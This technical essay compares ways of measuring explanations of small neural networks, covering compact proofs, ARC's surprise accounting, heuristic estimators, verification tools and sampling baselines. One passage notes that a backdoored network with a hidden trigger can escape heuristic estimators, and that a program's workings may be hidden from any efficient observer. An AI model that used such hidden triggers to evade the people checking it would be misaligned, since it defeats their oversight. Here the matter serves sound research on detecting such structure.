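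Most of the drop from a billion to 12,800 also comes from knowing the architecture. Anyone who knows the network's design can specify its behaviour on every input with its 8,320 weights, without understanding what it learned. The five tables have more entries than that because they are products of smaller tables, and the measure treats their entries as independent. A brute-force check with stored tables would also score 12,800 because it has the same five black boxes, even though it still works through all 16.8 million sequences. The argument about pure sequences, which accounts for most of the cubic proof's predicted saving, does not change the count.

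Longer inputs widen the gap. For twenty numbers, brute force leaves 2¹²⁶ dimensions, while the cubic proof's tables grow only to 14,848 entries, still about 2¹⁴.

### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton introduced ARC's measure in June 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. One starts with a fact about a network, such as its high accuracy, and asks how surprising the fact still is to someone who has the explanation. Information theory measures surprise in bits: an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score has two parts:

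total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part of the total counts the properties of the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The second part measures how improbable the behaviour is to someone who knows only what the explanation states. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves both read the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final gate joins the two halves. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

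Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise, one for each input the brute-force proof would check.

We first observe that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now carries log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits, so the total is 107.25 bits.

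The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 wires in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT. In the other seven pairs, either both wires do or neither does. Describing the NOTs this way takes 15 bits, one per pair. The two halves therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. If one of two matching gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs stay opposed, but if both are of the same type, the opposition roughly disappears. Without knowing the gate types, we expect the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final OR gives FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE, and the probability of that is now (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.219 instead of 0.25. Specifying the 256 outputs takes 91.17 bits, and adding the 16 bits of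 explanation gives 107.17, which is barely less than the total without the 15 extra bits.

They become useful with the last observation, that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

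| What one has noticed | Explanation, bits | Behaviour given the explanation, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOTs as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of ANDs and ORs as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last row amounts to a proof. It is probably also the best explanation available, because it lists exactly the 23 two-way choices that ARC's procedure for making the circuit fixes. ARC chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the halves with an OR. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

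The number of bits depends on the starting assumptions. Counting the OR as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were the only candidates and equally likely. If the gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, identifying it would take 4 bits. The circuit's tree shape adds no bits here because ARC treats it as given.

### Adding the two parts together

ARC compares the surprise of an explanation to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains after the explanation to the looseness of the proof's bound. Proof length is measured in operations and tightness in percentage points, so the two can't be added. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so we can rank any two explanations by their total surprise.

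Partial checks also don't lower the total. Writing down the circuit's output on 100 inputs uses 100 bits and leaves 156 unexplained, for a total of 256. Writing down every output takes 256 bits and leaves none unexplained. The total is the same for an empty explanation, a partial lookup table and a complete one, and only an observation that applies to many inputs at once can lower it. In the compact-proof comparisons, one has to correct for partial checks by hand, by comparing each proof with a partial check that has the same bound.

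If a network has memorized a list of facts, ARC accepts a lookup table of those facts as a good enough explanation, unless something about how the network generalizes allows an explanation with a lower total.

ARC notes a close resemblance to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula that statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset. For a model with *p* parameters, fitted to *n* data points, the BIC is

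*p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *L* is the probability that the model gives to the data. The first term is a charge for parameters and the second a charge for poor fit. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts the formula to bits, and the second term becomes exactly the surprise of the data given the model. The two methods answer different questions, though. The simplest model of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which fits perfectly and gives no reason why this particular circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and scores the reasons.

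### Few bits can mean many steps

In the circuit example, the explanation's size in bits is close to the number of steps needed to check it. The 23-bit explanation takes about 23 comparisons, whereas running 15 gates on 256 inputs takes 3,840 gate evaluations. The two measures can differ in other cases because surprise accounting counts bits only for facts that could have turned out otherwise. A deduction that would hold for any network adds no bits, however many steps it takes.

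A program a few lines long can generate the brute-force proof for Max-of-4 from the weights alone, which take up about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. The full record has 2⁴⁷ operations by the latest published count and about 2⁴⁰ by the hand count. The cubic verifier uses the same weights and a somewhat longer program to produce a record of 2²⁵ operations. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By that measure the two proofs are about equally complex, although brute force has about 4.2 million times as many steps by the published counts and about 33,000 times as many by the hand count.

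*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by an ARC researcher, discusses the same difficulty using AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed make up a short program that specifies every weight, but using that program would require repeating the training. The post suggests, as a guess, that a useful description might be a series of programs, from the shortest to longer ones that run faster. It adds that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

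Kolmogorov complexity has another drawback as a measure of understanding. A random string has nearly the highest complexity possible, even though the only thing worth knowing about it is that it is random. Sophistication, a related quantity, counts only the part of the description that captures structure and leaves out the part that looks random. This distinction matters for trained networks because much of what a short proof fails to capture, such as the leftover error in the Max-of-4 attention scores, behaves like noise.

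### Compact proofs as a test of explanations

The difference between bits and steps also affects a philosophical argument for compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework lists the qualities of a good explanation, combining four accounts from the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian account, an explanation is better the more probable it makes the data. Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning success on new data. David Deutsch requires that an explanation be hard to vary, so that people can't adjust its details to fit any result. In the nomological account, a good explanation uses general laws.

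Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to compare four interpretability methods. Of the four, only compact proofs are purely a way to evaluate explanations. They can be used to evaluate any causal explanation of a network's internals, whichever method produced it. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. A good explanation allows a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or a shorter proof of the same bound.

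Brute force has several explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation", and judge it causal, precise, accurate and falsifiable. They reject it mainly because it isn't simple. It also treats every input separately and predicts nothing new.

That verdict depends on how one measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it in three ways: the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity. Work on compact proofs instead measures the computation a verifier needs. Brute force would do about as well as the cubic proof on Kolmogorov complexity, so the case against brute force as an explanation rests on counting steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a proper definition of simplicity among the field's open problems.

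Their formula for "hard to vary" comes close to surprise accounting. An explanation qualifies if no small edit to it would increase

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

When both terms are measured in bits, this equals the negative of the total surprise. The final explanation of the circuit passes easily, because leaving out the pattern of ANDs and ORs would raise the total from 23 bits to 107.17.

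### The case for explanations that are not proofs

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but does not expect guarantees to work for large networks, because it considers the standard of proof too strict. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Each of these adds a worst-case error term, which loosens the bound.

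This stems from the general difficulty of proving that something lacks structure. Treating the digits of π as random gives an immediate estimate that a tenth of them are 0, but ARC considered a proof of this out of reach. ARC makes the same point about the output of cryptographic hash functions and the spread of a gas through a room. Interpretability researchers already reason informally in this way. In an image-recognition network, they might find that a neuron for detecting curves gets its input from an earlier curve detector. They then assume that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal, because nobody has found one, whereas a proof would have to rule it out.

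ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Anyone who finds more structure can revise the guess. The Max-of-4 attention scores support this approach, because treating the leftover factors as random numbers came far closer to the true error than the verifier's least compute-intensive upper bounds did. Gross and colleagues also suggest that relaxing worst-case assumptions to typical-case ones might limit how such errors build up.

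Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a network that finds the largest of ten numbers. (Wilson Wu led the study of group multiplication.) Gabriel Wu estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, over inputs in which all ten numbers differ. These make up about 48% of all sequences. The estimate follows the outline of the cubic proof, but it replaces worst cases with averages. For each possible largest number, the program

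1. finds the range of attention scores that the largest token and a randomly chosen smaller token can get, which it can do almost exactly from the stored tables;
2. puts these through softmax as if the ten scores were independent of one another;
3. adds up the contributions to each output score, again as if they were independent;
4. combines the output scores in the same way to get the probability of the right answer.

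The method stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its ten equal slices. To combine two distributions, it tries all 100 pairs of slices, sorts the results and groups them into ten new slices. The formula for the computation required is *v*³ + *v*² log *k* · *b*² log *b*, where *b* is the number of slices. It contains log *k* rather than the *k*² of the cubic proof because the ten inputs are interchangeable under the independence assumption.

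The program takes about 3 seconds. On a thoroughly trained network it gave 0.99992, against a true value of 0.99990. The cubic proof's bound for ten numbers averages 91.4%, but that figure is for plain accuracy over all sequences, on other networks.

A good estimate on one nearly perfect network is weak evidence, since almost any reasonable method would give a number close to 1. For a harder test, Gabriel Wu made 100 damaged networks with varying performance by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more slices lowered the estimates.

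Unlike a sound verifier, a heuristic estimate can err in that direction, and nothing in the calculation limits the size of the error. The danger is greatest when someone has hidden structure on purpose. If a network has a backdoor, meaning a rare trigger that makes it misbehave, an estimate that assumes no structure until someone finds it will leave the backdoor out. In its later post, ARC concedes that such estimators can perform terribly when their assumptions fail, and that most cryptographers believe a program's workings can be hidden from any efficient observer. As a remedy, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. ARC also conjectures that whenever a heuristic estimate fails, some further explanation exists that would correct it.

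Gabriel Wu did not calculate the surprise of this explanation in bits, but he strongly suspected that it would exceed the budget, which he put at roughly the number of the network's parameters. A network of this size for ten numbers has 8,512 weights, while the tables the program reads have more than 13,000 entries. If each entry added even one bit of surprise, the total would exceed the budget. An estimate can therefore be correct to within 0.002 percentage points and still fail as an explanation by ARC's measure.

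### Counting bits for trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies surprise accounting to a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC defines full understanding of a network as an estimate of its accuracy whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

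The smallest example that ARC works through has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The inputs are real numbers, so nobody could run the network on all of them. But the network uses ReLU and has no constant terms, which means that the plane of possible inputs divides into a few wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two output scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with both coefficients positive. ARC checks the wedges one by one and counts the surprise:

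| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the network into an equivalent standard form | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Deduce the arrangement of the wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The two steps that add no bits would work equally well for any weights with the same signs and sizes. The step that adds the most bits is the near-equality of two pairs of coefficients, which would be an unlikely coincidence in an untrained network. These facts determine the error rate almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remains. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimization, and is fairly comfortable calling the explanation a full understanding. Nobody measured the 40-bit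 figure, so it is a judgement. The only firm limit is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits each.

Checking wedge by wedge is a form of brute force, and ARC accepts it only because the network is so small. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so an explanation that checked every region of a deep network would take far more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes that it more or less fully understands the result.

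There are few other uses of surprise accounting. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library for interpretability, includes a function for the AlgZoo networks that is named after surprise accounting, but it returns how often a network and a proposed explanation agree on random inputs, not a number of bits. ARC itself now focuses on an estimate's error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to work with.

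The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last, and others compare the latest number with the maximum of the rest. ARC extended this idea by hand-building a 22-neuron network that reaches 99% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC does not count what it knows as an understanding of the trained network, because it cannot yet use that knowledge to estimate the 95.3% accuracy adequately.

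## Evidence from verification tools: when enumeration wins, and other measures of proof size

Engineers also use automatic verification tools to prove facts about neural networks. Given a network and a claim about its outputs, such a tool searches for a proof or a counterexample, and nobody has to understand the network first. If there are few enough possible inputs, checking every one by brute force competes with these tools and sometimes beats them.

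### A solver against plain enumeration

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* gives an example of brute force winning on a transformer designed so that a program can translate it into Python after training. For each number in a list, the network has to output how many distinct values occur as often as that number. The right output for 1, 5, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 1, 2, because only 1 occurs twice, while 5 and 2 each occur once.

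The researchers translated the network and the task into logical constraints and had Z3, a general-purpose solver, search for an input that the network gets wrong. Each input is a start marker followed by a list of numbers from a set of six. Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors on the 46,656 inputs with lists of six numbers. It had not finished after eight hours on the 279,936 inputs with lists of seven. The researchers then ran the Python program on all of these longer inputs and found no errors.

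They don't report how long the enumeration took, but it would have been faster than the abandoned query if each run took less than a tenth of a second. Programs extracted from networks of this size have about 2,000 lines, mostly lookups and counting, which a computer normally runs in milliseconds. Even on the query it finished, Z3 took 0.13 seconds per possible input, so reasoning about many inputs together saved little or no time.

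The timings don't show that the solver scales worse than enumeration. Adding a seventh number multiplies the number of inputs by 6, while eight hours is only 4.9 times as long as 5,923 seconds. The researchers caution that the running time for one program and one encoding doesn't establish a general law.

Enumeration also lists every failure. Enumerating the inputs of a simpler counting task revealed that one network was wrong on 42 of 335,922 inputs, and each of those 42 contained some value six or seven times. A solver query returns one counterexample at a time, and the researchers accepted each counterexample only after running the program on it, in case the translation into logic was faulty.

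A solver is more useful when a claim covers more inputs than anyone could list. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied small circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. The circuits choose a closing quotation mark or bracket to match the opening one. Each task has 128 inputs, and Somani notes that running all of them is enough to check that a circuit agrees with a reference program. But Somani also wanted to show that the circuit's choice stays the same under every small change to the numbers it passes to the output step. There are infinitely many such changes, so running the circuit on examples can't prove this.

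For this claim, a short formula can replace the solver's search if the network has no normalization layers, which rescale its internal numbers. If no number changes by more than *ε*, the right answer's lead over a wrong one can shrink by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' output weights. If the lead exceeds this bound for every wrong answer, the network still chooses the right one.

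Somani applied this formula to a circuit from a model the size of GPT-2, after removing the normalization and replacing an attention head with a short program. The checks went through a fixed list of 1,280 prompts one at a time and took 67 seconds. At this larger scale, the method therefore enumerates a list of prompts and uses a formula to cover the continuous changes around each one.

### Making the list of inputs finite

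Enumeration can also work on continuous inputs if the network rounds them first. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, tried this on networks like those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's designers computed a two-gigabyte table of turn advisories, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes. Each network takes a distance, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each input to the nearest value in the table, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 inputs.

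One test compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verification tool that analyses a network's internal computation. It used a property that usually takes verifiers the longest to check: the network should advise a strong left turn in a certain range of encounters with a nearby aircraft, even if its previous advice was a weak right turn.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171 s |
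| Run all 860,672 rounded inputs, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Run only the 60 rounded inputs that the property covers, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

The large network has about six times as many weights as the small one. Enumerating the whole list of inputs took 2.3 times as long on the large network, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. The time for enumeration depends only on the number of inputs and the time for one run, whereas ReluVal has to compute how the neurons combine. One pass through the list can also check any number of properties.

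However, the two methods prove different claims. ReluVal's result covers every real-valued input to the original network, while the enumeration covers only the network with the rounding step, so the aircraft has to use that step too. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for ACAS Xu because earlier simulations found that using the nearest table entry avoids collisions effectively. If the enumeration runs on the same software as the aircraft, its result also holds for the aircraft's floating-point arithmetic.

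Jia and Rinard recommend enumeration when the application can tolerate the rounding and there are few enough rounded inputs to run the network on all of them. That number quickly becomes too large as the network takes more inputs. For a network with ten inputs and 41 values for each, enumeration at the small network's speed would take about 190 years.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out the same limit and the method's main advantage, which is that it works for networks of any size or design because it only has to run them. They extended the method from single advisories to whole flights, because a network can satisfy properties like the one above and still steer an aircraft into a collision. Their program starts from the possible collisions and works backwards one second at a time, running the networks on rounded positions,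 headings and speeds to find which earlier states lead to a collision. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the rounded system is unsafe.

If the rounded system is unsafe, the rounding may only be too coarse. Bak and Tran therefore made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

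Enumeration is the better choice when the inputs are few, or rounding can make them few, and the network is large or hard to translate into logic. A verifier does better when there are very many inputs and the network has structure it can use, as with the card-number network in *Spec2Weights*.

### Counting proof vectors

Most verification tools for ReLU networks divide the problem by neuron instead of by input. Fixing which neurons output zero makes the whole network linear and easy to check. A complete tool, which always reaches an answer given enough time, picks a neuron, treats the two cases separately, and keeps splitting wherever it still can't decide.

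An incomplete tool avoids this search by using rough limits on each neuron's value, and sometimes has to answer "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the simplest of these tools ignore how the values depend on one another, which loosens the result just as treating worst cases separately loosens a compact proof.

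In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured the proofs that Marabou, a complete verification tool, produces when it finds that no input violates a claim. Each proof is a tree of case splits with a proof vector at the end of each branch. The vector lists one multiplier for each linear equation that describes the network. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that can't be true.

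For example, suppose a network's output is *y* = *f*₂ + 2*f*₃, where *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the outputs of ReLU neurons and so are never negative. To show that *y* can't be −1 or less, multiply the equation *f*₂ + 2*f*₃ − *y* = 0 by −2. This gives

−2*f*₂ − 4*f*₃ + 2*y* = 0

If *y* were at most −1, the left side would be at most −2, so it could not equal 0.

During verification, Marabou also deduces tighter limits on individual neurons, called lemmas, each with its own proof vector. Isac and colleagues define the size of a proof as the total number of vectors for lemmas and branch ends. They separately measure how long the proof takes to check.

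Marabou stores every lemma it finds, including many that the finished proof never uses. Isac and colleagues wrote a program that starts from each contradiction and traces which lemmas it depends on, directly or through other lemmas. The program then removes lemmas that the contradiction can hold without. The contradiction holds as long as a sum is negative, so if the sum is −2 with a lemma and −1 without it, the lemma can be removed. The program tries the lemmas that contribute least first and continues as long as the sum stays negative.

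These are the averages over the queries that all versions of the tool solved:

| Networks | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Digit recognition | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
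| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Text classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The number of vectors fell by between 37% and 82%. The change in the time to verify the networks and produce the proofs ranged from a 2% decrease to a 24% increase.

Checking time doesn't closely follow the number of vectors. The control-system and robot-navigation proofs both lost 69% of their vectors, but checking time fell by 81% for the control-system proofs and 66% for the robot-navigation proofs. Isac and colleagues suspect that the remaining lemmas have vectors with more zeros, which are quicker to check. Some of the saving also came from better data structures, which alone cut checking time on ACAS Xu by 30% without removing any vectors.

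A count of vectors also leaves out their length. An ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, so its 52,890 vectors can hold up to 32 million numbers, while the network has about 13,000 weights. The count is useful for comparing two proofs of the same claim about the same network, but much less so for comparing networks.

Somani uses another measure, the number of logical assertions needed to describe a circuit to the solver. This number fell from about 113,000 per connection to 66,000 after Somani removed the normalization layers, and to 31,000 in a circuit where short programs had replaced the learned attention patterns. It measures the size of the problem given to the solver, not the work needed to solve it, which may be much more or much less.

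The shortened Marabou proofs establish the same claims as the originals, and shortening them required no new understanding of the networks. The length of any particular proof is therefore only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof, and some of it may come from inefficient bookkeeping. The same caution applies to the Max-of-4 proofs, where storing tables made even the brute-force proof much shorter.

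### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Theorems about the difficulty of verification concern the worst case, so they don't settle how much a proof can save on a particular network. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a claim is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise result about brute force over the regions in which a ReLU network is linear, such as the wedges in ARC's 10-weight example. A network with *d* inputs, ℓ layers and at most *n* neurons in each hidden layer has at most about *n* to the power (ℓ − 1)*d* such regions, and a simple algorithm can check them one by one. The paper shows that no algorithm can do much better than this on every network, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely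 held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time.

This brute-force method enumerates regions, whereas the brute-force proof for Max-of-4 enumerates inputs. The theorem also concerns the worst network of a given size, and a trained network may be far easier. Jia and Rinard's small network has five inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula allows 50²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁴²) regions, yet ReluVal checked a property of that network in 0.6 seconds. The property covers only a small part of the input space, and a trained network usually has far fewer regions than the formula allows.

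The theorem describes how an algorithm's running time must grow over an infinite family of networks. It gives no number for one fixed network, since a trivial program can always print the right answer for that network. The relevant measure for a single network is the length of its shortest proof. Most complexity theorists expect that some networks have no short proof of safety, because otherwise the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, but this doesn't settle whether a particular trained network is one of them. A compact-proof verifier can also return a useless bound on a hard network and still be sound, so hard networks don't stop it from doing well on others.

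Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that some networks remain hard to verify exactly after a little random noise is added to their weights, so their hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among those weights. The proof turns a logic puzzle with *m* conditions into a network with four neurons per condition. If the puzzle has a solution, the network's largest output is well above a threshold, and otherwise it is well below. This margin and the combined effect of noise on all the weights both grow in proportion to *m*, but for small enough noise the margin stays larger, and the answer almost never changes. An exact verifier that was fast on average for every noisy network could therefore be used to solve the puzzles quickly, and with them every NP problem.

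Soltanalian says that the theorem doesn't predict how long verification takes on trained networks. Verification could be easy if a network has few inputs, few neurons that can switch on or off, or comfortable margins from training. One has to examine a given network to find out whether it has these properties, so measured verification times are better evidence about that network than the theorems are.

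### Proofs that are quick to check but slow to make

Cryptographers can make almost any computation quick to check by using a succinct proof, in which a prover does the whole computation and then convinces a verifier of the result. Many of these proofs use sumcheck, which confirms the total of a function over all settings of its 0-or-1 inputs. To count a network's correct answers, the function would be 1 for each input the network gets right and 0 for each one it gets wrong.

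The prover first writes the function as a polynomial, so that it also has values at other numbers. Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is 1 unless both inputs are 0. Its total over the four settings is 3, and the prover can show this as follows:

1. The prover sends *s*(*x*) = *x* + 1, which is *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1).
2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 3, then picks a random number, say 5, and works out *s*(5) = 6.
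3. The prover sends *t*(*y*) = 5 − 4*y*, which is *g*(5, *y*).
4. The verifier checks that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = 6, picks another random number, say 3, and checks that *t*(3) and *g*(5, 3) are both −7.

A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false polynomial in step 1, such as 2*x* + 1. This agrees with the true one only at *x* = 0, so after a random choice of *x*, the prover almost always has to defend another false total in the next round. In the last step, the verifier calculates *g* directly and detects the error. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes the chance of missing a false claim negligible.

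Each round of a sumcheck handles one binary variable, so a sum over 2ⁿ settings takes *n* rounds. A Max-of-4 input sequence can be written with 24 binary digits, so 24 rounds would confirm a sum over all 16.8 million sequences. A whole network is too complicated to treat as one short polynomial, so the systems described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) chain sumchecks layer by layer and use lookup tables for functions such as the exponentials in softmax. A cryptographic fingerprint called a commitment prevents the prover from changing the weights midway.

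The prover saves no work, because it has to go through all the remaining terms in every round of each sumcheck and account for every intermediate value in the network. According to Xia and colleagues, checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but proving a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

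The verifier's work alone doesn't show whether a proof explains the network. A succinct version of brute force on Max-of-4 would take very little work to check, but the prover would have run the network on every sequence and learned nothing about how it works. A succinct version of the cubic proof would save the verifier little more, since its 178,816 cases would take 18 rounds instead of 24. The explanation would mainly reduce the prover's work, which would start from a computation of about 2²⁵ operations instead of about 2⁴⁰.

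Succinct proofs also get around the floor on proof length, because the verifier can work from the fingerprint instead of reading the weights.

Many of these systems are designed to hide the reasons for a result. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything further about why. The paper's system, PANDA, lets a company prove that small changes to an input won't alter its network's answer, while keeping the weights secret. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof takes 5 minutes to make and 10 seconds to check.

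PANDA also illustrates why the prover's computation is the more informative measure. Zhong and colleagues report that earlier private proofs of robustness relied on exponential-time algorithms, and that existing work on fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 parameters. PANDA builds on CROWN, a fast incomplete verification method, so its prover's computation grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The prover also does its search for good limits on each neuron outside the proof, which includes only a check of those limits, much as Gross and colleagues did with singular value decomposition.

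Succinct proofs give a weaker guarantee than ordinary proof systems, in which a false statement has no valid proof. With sumcheck, a dishonest prover has a tiny chance of getting a false total accepted. Systems that rely on commitments also need the cryptographic assumption that nobody with realistic computing power can find a convincing proof of a false statement, though such proofs may exist. For someone who only needs assurance about a network's accuracy, these risks may be smaller than the risk of a software bug.

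For measuring explanations, though, the distinction is a reason to exclude succinct proofs. Gross's remedy for proof assistants that hide computation is to count the checker's time, but this would not exclude succinct proofs, because they are quick to check. To exclude them, one must either require an ordinary deductive proof or also count the prover's work.

On Max-of-20, the prover's work makes the succinct version of brute force impossible. A single sumcheck over all the inputs would take only 120 rounds, but the prover would first have to add up 2¹²⁰ terms.

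## Random sampling as the alternative baseline

In practice, developers estimate a network's accuracy from a random sample of inputs. The number of runs they need depends on how precise the estimate must be, and hardly at all on how many inputs are possible. A compact proof that needs millions of times less computation than brute force may therefore save little or no computation compared with random sampling.

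### How many random inputs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough for any network. If a tester draws *N* inputs independently and at random, the probability that the accuracy on the sample differs from the true accuracy by *t* or more is at most

2 exp(−2*Nt*²)

For the estimate to be within 0.01 of the true accuracy with a failure probability of one in a million, the sample size *N* has to be at least ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 73,000. A single run on Max-of-4 takes about 2¹⁶ FLOPs by the hand count, so the whole sample takes about 2³² FLOPs, and brute force takes 230 times as many.

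The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ (about 34 million) FLOPs and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A random sample of 73,000 ordinary runs takes nearly 150 times as many and would typically support a claim of about 98.9%. The stored tables that speed up brute force reduce the sample's computation to about 44 million operations, close to the proof's total.

Hoeffding's inequality also asks for more runs than a nearly perfect network needs, because it has to hold for networks of any accuracy. Suppose a tester only wants to match the cubic proof's bound. If a network's true accuracy were below 95.3%, the chance of it getting 287 random inputs right in a row would be less than 0.953²⁸⁷, which is one in a million. So 287 correct answers in a row support a claim of 95.3% with the same confidence as before. The same calculation works for the shorter proofs:

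| Bound to match | Proof's FLOPs | Correct random runs in a row | FLOPs for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.3% (cubic) | 34 million | 287 | 19 million |
| 70.2% (best sub-cubic) | 2.1 million | 40 | 2.7 million |
| 28.3% (fully quadratic) | 2.1 million | 11 | 0.7 million |

Sampling takes about as much computation as the proofs, or less, even without stored tables. A network of average accuracy gets 287 inputs right in a row about 80% of the time. A tester who allows for one mistake needs about 350 runs, which still take fewer FLOPs than the cubic proof.

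Longer inputs favour sampling further. On Max-of-20, a sample of 73,000 is still enough, though each run now takes about 379,000 FLOPs. The total is about 2³⁵ FLOPs, compared with the published 2¹⁴⁸ for brute force. The cubic proof takes 2²⁹ FLOPs to guarantee 88.4% accuracy, and 113 correct answers in a row would support the same figure with less than a tenth of that compute. The cubic proof takes exponentially less compute than enumeration but saves nothing over sampling here. It does give a different kind of result, a guarantee rather than statistical evidence.

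### What the proof adds

The sample's one-in-a-million failure probability is the chance of drawing inputs that make a bad network look good, which nothing in the sample would reveal. A valid proof doesn't carry this risk. For most purposes the risk hardly matters, and sampling is more rigorous in one respect, because it runs the deployed network with its rounding errors included, while the published compact proofs still lack a correction for rounding.

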